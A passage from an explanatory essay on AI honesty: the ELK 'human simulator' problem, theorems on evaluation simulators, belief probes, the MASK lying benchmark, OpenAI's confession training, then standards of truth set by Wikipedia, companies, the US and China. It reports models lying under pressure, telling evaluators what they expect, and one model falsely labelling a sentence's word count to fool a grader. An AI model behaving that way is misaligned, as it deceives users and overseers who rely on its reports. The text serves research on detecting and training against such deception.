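| Fault too subtle for the engineer | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that its evaluator would mark correct. If the training set contains only programs of the first two kinds, every label is right, and the simulator and an honest model both earn the full reward. They differ only on the third kind, where the developer most needs an honest answer. Christiano and colleagues had called the simulator the "human simulator". They called the honest model, which translates what it knows into human terms, the "direct translator".

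Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this situation. The first is that if evaluators make *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable when the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of fault in 80% of the programs that contain it. A model that recognises the fault earns the reward 20% of the time by reporting it and 80% of the time by calling the program correct, so the best policy is dishonest. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of all programs, the honest verdict still earns the reward 90% of the time.

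Evaluators often make predictable mistakes, as the judges hired by Wen, Zhong and colleagues did when programs were hard to read. But the theorem describes a system that has reached the best possible score, and real training usually stops short of that. Dishonesty also doesn't raise an evaluation simulator's score on questions that the evaluator gets right, so the simulator could be truthful nearly all the time.

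The other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training process does not distinguish between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so the reward cannot favour either. The theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely it is.

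### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get labels that would penalise the simulator. In one, a person operates the vault, deceives other people who are watching, and then labels the result. A model that imitates the watchers would get these examples wrong. But a model could get them right by working out what a very thorough watcher would conclude, and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

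Another option is to have AI assistants teach that physics to the people who label the model's answers. Christiano and colleagues reply that training may find useful patterns much faster than people can learn to understand them, even with help, so the most capable model could stay ahead of the labelers. They require a solution to work in the worst case they can imagine, a much higher standard than working on most questions. In their setting, one undetected theft could be catastrophic. For a model that answers questions about history, a developer might accept a method that usually works.

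### Looking inside the model

The theorem about faultless feedback does not apply if training favours honest systems for some reason other than their answers. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would produce the direct translator without extra help, because the model already represents what is happening and only has to put it into words. They also looked for penalties that would favour the translator, but found counterexamples to those they tried.

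A developer could also use information from inside the model, as in one proposal described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. An evaluation simulator has to predict what people will believe, so its internal activity should contain a description of how people reason. A second model would predict people's behaviour from that activity, and training could penalise a system whose activity makes this easy. However, an honest model's activity may also help to predict people's beliefs, since people are often right. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from a model's internals to future work, so their results do not rule it out.

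Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. In the vault example, people might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the system records what occupies each point in space. Translating between these descriptions is simple. But a more advanced system might have no concept that corresponds to a diamond, and they ask what an honest answer would mean in that case. The claim "Eating meat is wrong" raises the same difficulty even without an advanced system. A moral realist could include wrongness among the variables of the actual environment, but an error theorist would leave it out, and there would then be no variable to check the answer against, as the definition of a truthful answer requires.

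### Criteria for belief

These theorems take the system's beliefs as given. With a real language model, researchers have to find out what those beliefs are, and the usual methods for people do not carry over. An economist can learn which of two events someone thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event will earn them a dollar if it happens. That method relies on the person wanting the dollar, but a language model cannot spend money, and nobody knows whether money would motivate it.

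Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs in the model's internal vectors. They give four criteria for counting a representation as belief-like, and a model can meet each to a varying degree.

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where the model should know the answers, the beliefs that researchers decode should be mostly true. Philosophers who study how to interpret an unknown language make a similar assumption. They begin by supposing that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.
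- *Coherence*: the beliefs should roughly obey logic and probability theory, and rewording a sentence should not change them. The method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter its vectors so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

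No single criterion is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone fails because what most Westerners believe is also coherent, the same problem that undermined the label-free probes. Use is hard to test because accurate beliefs help a model whether it informs people or deceives them. Other researchers found some evidence against uniformity, since truth seems to lie in different directions for positive and negative statements about cities.

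Researchers can apply the accuracy criterion only to claims that they know to be true or false, and that they expect the model to know about too. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this excludes much of philosophy and economics, future events, and any science that is not fully settled. For example, they would leave out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will". They considered asking only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

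### True, false or neither

Researchers who train a probe on ordinary true/false labels may decode human knowledge instead of the model's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A dataset labels this false because Bissau is not in Congo. But a model that has never encountered Bissau has no belief about it, and the label trains the probe to find one.

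They therefore sort statements into three classes according to the support they have in the model's own knowledge, K. For a statement s and two chosen thresholds, t and u:

- s is *true* for the model if P(s | K) ≥ t;
- s is *false* for the model if P(not s | K) ≥ u;
- otherwise s is *neither*.

With both thresholds at 0.7, for example, a statement would count as "neither" if the model assigned it a probability of 0.4 and its negation 0.3. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the model may lack support for either. CCS, by contrast, penalises a probe for producing such probabilities.

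Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad created examples of the third class, "neither", by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their probe has three classifiers, one for each class, and converts their scores into probabilities. It uses the vectors for every word, whereas most earlier probes used only the last word's. When it is uncertain, it can return a set of labels, such as "true or neither". Across 16 models, they found that common probes were unreliable and sometimes did worse than simply asking the model. They also found that models do not encode falsehood as the opposite of truth, and that "neither" has its own signal.

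The third class represents a model's ignorance better than a forced choice between true and false does, but the true and false examples still have human labels. The probe outputs a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the dataset's label with a chosen probability, so the guarantee concerns agreement with the dataset, not with the model's beliefs. Invented towns also differ from other unknowns. A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess but a lot about minimum wages, so a probe that labels claims about Staakess "neither" may not do the same for claims about minimum wages that the model doesn't know to be true or false.

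### Answers under pressure

A behavioural test avoids the need to interpret internal vectors. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, if its answers to related questions agree. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions when the answer is a yes or no. They then ask in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a misleading press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier lie.

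A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the two claims. Under this definition, a lie is a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made in a setting where it would mislead someone. Evasive responses do not count as lies, nor do responses from a model with no consistent belief. The table applies the definition to hypothetical model answers about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%.

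| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 9% | 9% | Yes | No |
| 9% | 11.4% | No | No |

Only the last column depends on the actual poverty rate. In the last row, the model counts as lying even though its answer under pressure is true.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among ten well-known models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that honesty can fall as accuracy rises. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

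The measurements are reasonably reliable. The automatic results matched the researchers' labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The second check is weaker because it relies on the tested model's own account.

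MASK can measure honesty without reference to the truth, but only if the model believes its neutral answer. An evaluation simulator would break this assumption. In a neutral conversation, it could tell people what they expect to hear, then repeat that answer under pressure, and the benchmark would score it as honest. If a developer used the comparison between the two answers to reward a model in training, the model could get full reward by giving the same falsehood both times. Ren and colleagues also use only facts that people can verify, so the benchmark does not test whether a model is honest about disputed subjects such as minimum wages.

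### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty directly. The model answers a request and is then prompted for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

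In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can report itself. The model earns a reward for confessing and keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving. The researchers hypothesize that this will lead to fully honest confessions.

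OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI reports that most of the failures occurred because the model was confused, for example because it didn't realise it had broken an instruction. Those confessions would be honest but false.

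The reward model scored each confession on how complete and well supported it was, without ground-truth labels showing whether the original answer complied. OpenAI argues that this works because a true account is usually easier to produce than a false one that withstands scrutiny. To test the idea, its researchers had a weak model grade both the answers and the confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the weak grader, and their accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. But the confessions became more honest, until they covered nearly all of the model's violations.

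This is the best evidence so far that an imperfect grader can reward honesty, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. The argument about ease also weakens as models improve. A model that can predict which violations the grader will overlook can leave them out of its confession without inventing an elaborate story, and the theorem about learnable mistakes implies that a sufficiently capable model would do so if that earned a higher reward. Confessions also cover less than truth in general, because a model that sincerely but wrongly believes astronomers discovered Neptune in 1864 has no violation to report.

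### Ground truth about beliefs

Rewarding honesty requires ground truth about the model's beliefs instead of about the world. The reward depends on labelling claims such as "this model believes that minimum-wage rises reduce employment" as true or false. A probe gets this label by extrapolating from claims with known answers, MASK treats the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, and OpenAI relies on a grader's opinion.

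Rewarding honesty instead of truth can still help. Herrmann and Levinstein's approach requires agreed answers only about things like capital cities. If a model represents belief in the same way across topics, researchers could identify what it believes about minimum wages without having a view of their own. But they could not check the result against the facts about wages, and a probe that had learned to detect what most economists think, rather than what the model believes, might pass every test on capital cities. They could get some evidence by altering the representation and seeing how the model's advice changes, though Herrmann and Levinstein say comprehensive tests of this kind do not yet exist.

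Even a perfect reading would tell a user only what the model believes. That is useful for the year of Neptune's discovery, because people have compared the model's beliefs about such things with the records and found them usually accurate. People can't make that comparison for "Eating meat is wrong", so an honest model would report only the view its training gave it.

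## Who sets the standard of truth in practice

Training determines how a model answers questions on disputed subjects, and people write the rules for that training. Companies, governments and volunteers have written standards of truth for AI systems or for the texts those systems are trained on. None of the standards below defines truth. They differ in who writes them, who applies them, who can appeal and how easily an interested party could take control of them.

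### Negligent falsehoods

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed a standard for AI systems that prohibits *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A ban on lying would be harder to enforce because laws on human lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and nobody has a reliable way to determine an AI system's intentions. A ban on harmful falsehoods would require evaluators to trace how each statement affected the people who heard it. To judge negligence, evaluators need only the statement, the information available when the system made it and the abilities of AI systems at the time.

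In one version of the proposal, evaluators use everything known, including later discoveries, to give a statement s an accuracy score g(s) between 0 and 1. A group of benchmark AI systems with limited resources gives it a second score, b(s). The statement is a negligent falsehood if

g(s) < τ and b(s) < τ,

where τ is a threshold the evaluators choose in advance. The table uses hypothetical scores and a threshold of 0.3.

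| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune was discovered in 1864 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Negligent |
| Medical advice that a trial overturned a month later | 0.10 | 0.90 | Probably false, but not negligent |
| A new result that the benchmark systems wrongly reject | 0.90 | 0.20 | Acceptable |

The benchmark score protects a system that relied on good evidence, but it also excuses any mistake that all current systems share. Repeating a myth that every model had absorbed would never count as negligent. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own systems for comparison, though this could be expensive. Evans and colleagues would not judge a system by its own abilities, because a company could then escape penalties by releasing a weak system.

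Certification bodies would test systems against the standard before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on complaints afterwards. Industry or government could set them up. Inexpensive software could screen most statements, leaving the hardest cases to expert panels or to juries of randomly chosen people with time to study the subject. Developers could present evidence, and evaluators could reverse the penalty for a statement that later turned out to be true. The evaluators would have to understand each topic at least as well as the system they were judging. Human experts could do that on almost every question in 2021, but this is less certain now.

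Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship. The pressure would often be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as with minimum wages, but it can also be strong where the evidence is clear, as with evolution and intelligent design. They recommend that AI systems remain free to propose unorthodox views with suitable caveats, that past rulings not bind later ones too strongly, and that the rules not spread to human speech. These safeguards would limit the damage, but a captured body could still punish a system for stating an unwelcome truth by ruling that it had done so too confidently.

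### Wikipedia's verifiability policy

Wikipedia has worked without a definition of truth for more than twenty years. Its policy used to open with the rule that the threshold for including a claim was "verifiability, not truth". Editors removed that phrase from the opening in 2012 but kept the principle. Readers must be able to check that a claim comes from a reliable published source, and editors cannot add a claim without one, even if they are certain it is true. If reliable sources disagree, the article should describe the main views in proportion to their support in those sources.

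An editor can cite a history of astronomy for the claim about Neptune. The article reports what different economists have found about minimum wages. It also reports who considers eating meat wrong and why, which is the attribution policy described earlier for labelling moral claims.

Volunteers write and apply this policy. Any editor can challenge a claim on an article's discussion page and ask other editors to join the debate. Editors also judge sources. In 2017, for example, editors of the English edition decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable. An elected committee can punish misconduct but does not rule on what articles should say.

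The policy fails when the sources are wrong or copy one another. In 2008 a student added a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. According to a 2014 article in The New Yorker, newspapers and a university press book repeated the name, and editors could then cite published sources for it.

Specialists can also be overruled when they are correct. In *The 'Undue Weight' of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described his attempts to correct the article on the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The article stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants to the bombing. The trial records contained weeks of testimony, but other editors reversed his corrections because most published histories took the older view. A rule of following the majority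 of sources protects readers from cranks but delays corrections like his.

The Croatian edition shows how a group can capture such a system. A 2021 assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that a small group of administrators had controlled the edition for years and slanted its coverage of history towards Croatian nationalism, playing down the crimes of the fascist regime that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The written policy had not changed, but the people applying it had driven out their opponents. Outsiders could spot the distortion by comparing the edition with those in other languages, and the wider Wikimedia community had the power to intervene.

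AI developers who rely on published sources face the same problems. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, describe "data voids", topics on which so little information exists that a hostile group can become the main source. They recommend giving more weight in training to authoritative sources and less to medical pages that rely heavily on low-impact journals. Developers who do this have to judge sources, as Wikipedia's editors do in public.

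### The laboratories' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in May 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the first version, OpenAI asked who determines what counts as a fact but left the question open. In the 2025 versions, it asked its models to describe significant views on a contested question, especially those that reliable sources support, and to represent the balance of evidence on scientific questions. On moral questions, a model should usually avoid taking a side unless nearly everyone in the world would agree, as they would about murdering innocent people for fun. The rule about reliable sources resembles Wikipedia's, but the model applies it in private conversations, so other readers cannot see or dispute its choice of sources.

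In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly. Its confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning even where these conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude therefore depends less on official sources and more on judgement that Anthropic trained.

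Anthropic also declines to choose a theory of ethics. It uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. Evans and colleagues similarly set aside the theory of truth in a footnote. In both cases, someone still has to decide whether to treat "eating meat is wrong" as contested, like claims about abortion, or as settled, like the claim that murder is wrong.

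Elon Musk's company xAI claims to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Several episodes in 2025 tested the claim:

- In February, users discovered that the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval.
- In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions.
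- In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", accused Grok of repeating the established media and said he was working on it.
- In July, new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days it was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said that a code change had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users of X.
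- Later that month, users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. xAI then instructed it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

xAI described the episodes in February and May as unauthorised, so they are better evidence of weak controls than of company policy. Musk's response in June is more revealing, because the owner declared an answer false and promised to change the model. Together, the episodes show how little a stated commitment to truth settles, since every set of instructions was compatible with a sincere belief that the media are wrong and Musk is right. They also show the value of publication. Once Grok's instructions were public, outsiders could trace some of its behaviour to particular sentences. A change made through training would be much harder to find.

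### "Truth-seeking" in US procurement

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for factual information, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

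The first principle resembles the approach of Evans and colleagues, who would also penalise overconfidence. The second principle weakens the first, because the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Researchers study both, but their results are disputed. Under the first principle, a model asked whether unconscious bias affects hiring should follow the evidence, but a vendor could reasonably worry that some answers would violate the second. A later president could replace the list with another.

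OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to carry out the order. It restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI and sets no test of truth. Agencies judge compliance mainly from the vendor's own documents, such as its usage policy and summaries of training and evaluation. For riskier uses, they can ask how the model responds to contradictory information, how it performed on bias tests, and whether the vendor changed it to satisfy a foreign government. Agency staff must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

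Two large buyers have since applied the order differently. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause omits most of the earlier references to "unbiased AI principles" and an earlier ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately, objectively and with due uncertainty. They must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model's outputs less truthful. The government can test models for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.

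Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An official could reject a vendor simply by deciding that some content is ideological.

The Pentagon kept the original principles. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the Pentagon's October 2026 guidance provides standard contract language for them and gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an apparent violation. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly. The same answer from the same model could therefore bring a formal notice from one department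 and no response from another.

### China's rules on accuracy

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the general public, not just to government purchases. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 8 requires providers whose staff label data by hand to write clear labelling rules and check samples of the labels for accuracy. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that would undermine state power or national unity.

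As in the United States, the final wording was milder than an earlier draft, which in April 2023 would have required all generated content to be "true and accurate". No language model could have met that requirement. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable.

For services with high safety requirements, such as medical information, a 2024 technical document counts content as inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common knowledge or "mainstream" understanding. This test is usable for a doctor's question about a common drug, but it would count a correct new finding as an error until opinion changed.

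The Measures remain in force. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) reports that China has not yet passed a dedicated AI law. Enforcement has increased. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reports that regulators removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine open-source datasets in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. The second phase targets disinformation, among other things. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that the main chatbots now have tighter review of their training data and output. Both outlets belong to the state or the ruling party, and the figures do not show how much of the removed material was false rather than unwelcome.

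The state wrote this standard and enforces it, so it does not need to capture it. A provider can comply without stating any falsehoods. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek's chatbot declined to answer when reporters asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

The table compares who has a say under each arrangement.

| Standard | Who writes it | Who applies it | Who can contest a verdict |
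|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent falsehoods (proposal) | Industry or government | Certification and adjudication bodies | Developers, with evidence |
| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Volunteer editors | Any editor |
| Company rules | The company | The company and its model | Users can send feedback but have no right of appeal |
| US procurement | The White House and agencies | Contracting officials | Vendors, under contract law |
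| China's Measures | State regulators | Providers and regulators | Providers can challenge penalties; users can file complaints |

### Kosovo, Crimea and three chatbots

In 2025 a research team in Kosovo from Action for Democratic Society, which runs the fact-checking site Hibrid.info, tested how far chatbots from different countries diverge. The team put 100 standard prompts to ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice, starting a new chat for each prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The prompts covered Kosovo's independence, the legacy of the Balkan wars, relations with the European Union, and comparisons such as Crimea and Cyprus. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes the study, which Mehmeti led.

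Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and often used very similar wording, especially on Kosovo and the region, although both gave some fabricated information. Alice refused or evaded questions more often, and its answers showed more ideological slant. The team also asked three sensitive questions from six Balkan countries. Answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed fairly consistent, while Alice sometimes refused to answer and sometimes replied in Russian or a mix of languages, even though every prompt was in English.

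These findings depend on how the team decided which answers were correct. Mehmeti writes that the team checked the responses for factual accuracy and interviewed experts to verify and interpret the results. She does not name the reference works, court rulings or official positions that settled disputed cases, or say how the team handled disagreement among the experts.

Who the evaluator is matters more for some questions than for others. Two international courts have ruled that the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica was genocide, so an evaluator can cite their judgements even though some politicians reject them. "Is Kosovo an independent state?" is harder. Kosovo governs itself and more than 100 countries recognise it, but Serbia, Russia, China and several EU members do not. Whether recognition makes something a state is disputed in international law. An evaluator in Pristina and one in Belgrade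 could agree on every event since 1999 and still label the answer "yes" differently. An answer that states who recognises Kosovo and who doesn't would avoid the problem, but a user might fairly call it an evasion.

The refusals and the changes of language are firmer evidence, because anyone can observe them without deciding whether Kosovo is a state. The similarity between ChatGPT and DeepSeek suggests that a model's country of origin does not determine its answers on subjects its government cares less about. The shared answers may still be wrong, because models often share errors. Euronews (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. Policy Genome, a research project, asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda on Ukraine and found that the language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain disinformation.

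### One standard, several standards or a public vote

A single standard would give everyone the same answer to the same question. Users would know what a certificate meant, and companies could not choose the most lenient certifier. A single standard is attractive for drug doses and building codes, where inconsistent answers can kill people and specialists largely agree.

The main objection to a single authority is that its mistakes would reach every model. If it mislabels 5% of true-or-false claims, all models learn the same wrong answers and users have no warning. Three independent bodies with the same error rate would all be wrong on only about 0.01% of claims and would disagree on about 14%, which would show users where to look more closely. A single authority is also a more valuable target, because whoever captures it controls every answer. John Stuart Mill made a related argument in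 *On Liberty* (1859), that to silence an opinion is to assume one's own infallibility.

Rival standards are rarely independent. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written rival to Wikipedia. Many of its early articles closely followed Wikipedia's text, so agreement between the two was weak evidence that either was right. Competition also rewards the standard that customers prefer, and people may prefer to hear that they are right. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice already compete, but someone who asks only one of them about Crimea will not see that they disagree.

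Evans and colleagues favour a compromise in which rules would prohibit egregious falsehoods but leave room for reasonable views to differ. This seems the most defensible of the arrangements, but someone must still decide which claims are egregious. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the virus that causes COVID-19. It stopped removing them in May, after scientists and the US government began to take a possible laboratory origin more seriously. The claim had not been proved, but it no longer looked obviously false. Evaluators applying a common minimum standard therefore need a quick way to reopen past decisions, which is easier if they publish their reasons.

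Some researchers would let the public make some of the decisions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and placed more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on the public's rules performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2025 OpenAI compared its *Model Spec* with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries, then decided for itself which changes to adopt.

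Public participation spreads power beyond a company or ministry, and a randomly chosen jury is hard to capture because nobody knows in advance who will sit on it. Organisers can still influence the result by choosing the participants, questions and briefing material. Americans also cannot speak for users in Kosovo or Serbia, and if a sample included people from both places, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

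Records should prevail over a vote on factual questions such as when Neptune was discovered. The public has a stronger claim to decide how likely an error must be before a model should stay silent, which mistakes deserve the heaviest penalties, and when a moral question is open enough that the model should present several views. These decisions affect everyone who uses the system, and expertise in astronomy or economics does not settle them. Community Notes goes further by letting users' ratings decide which notes appear.
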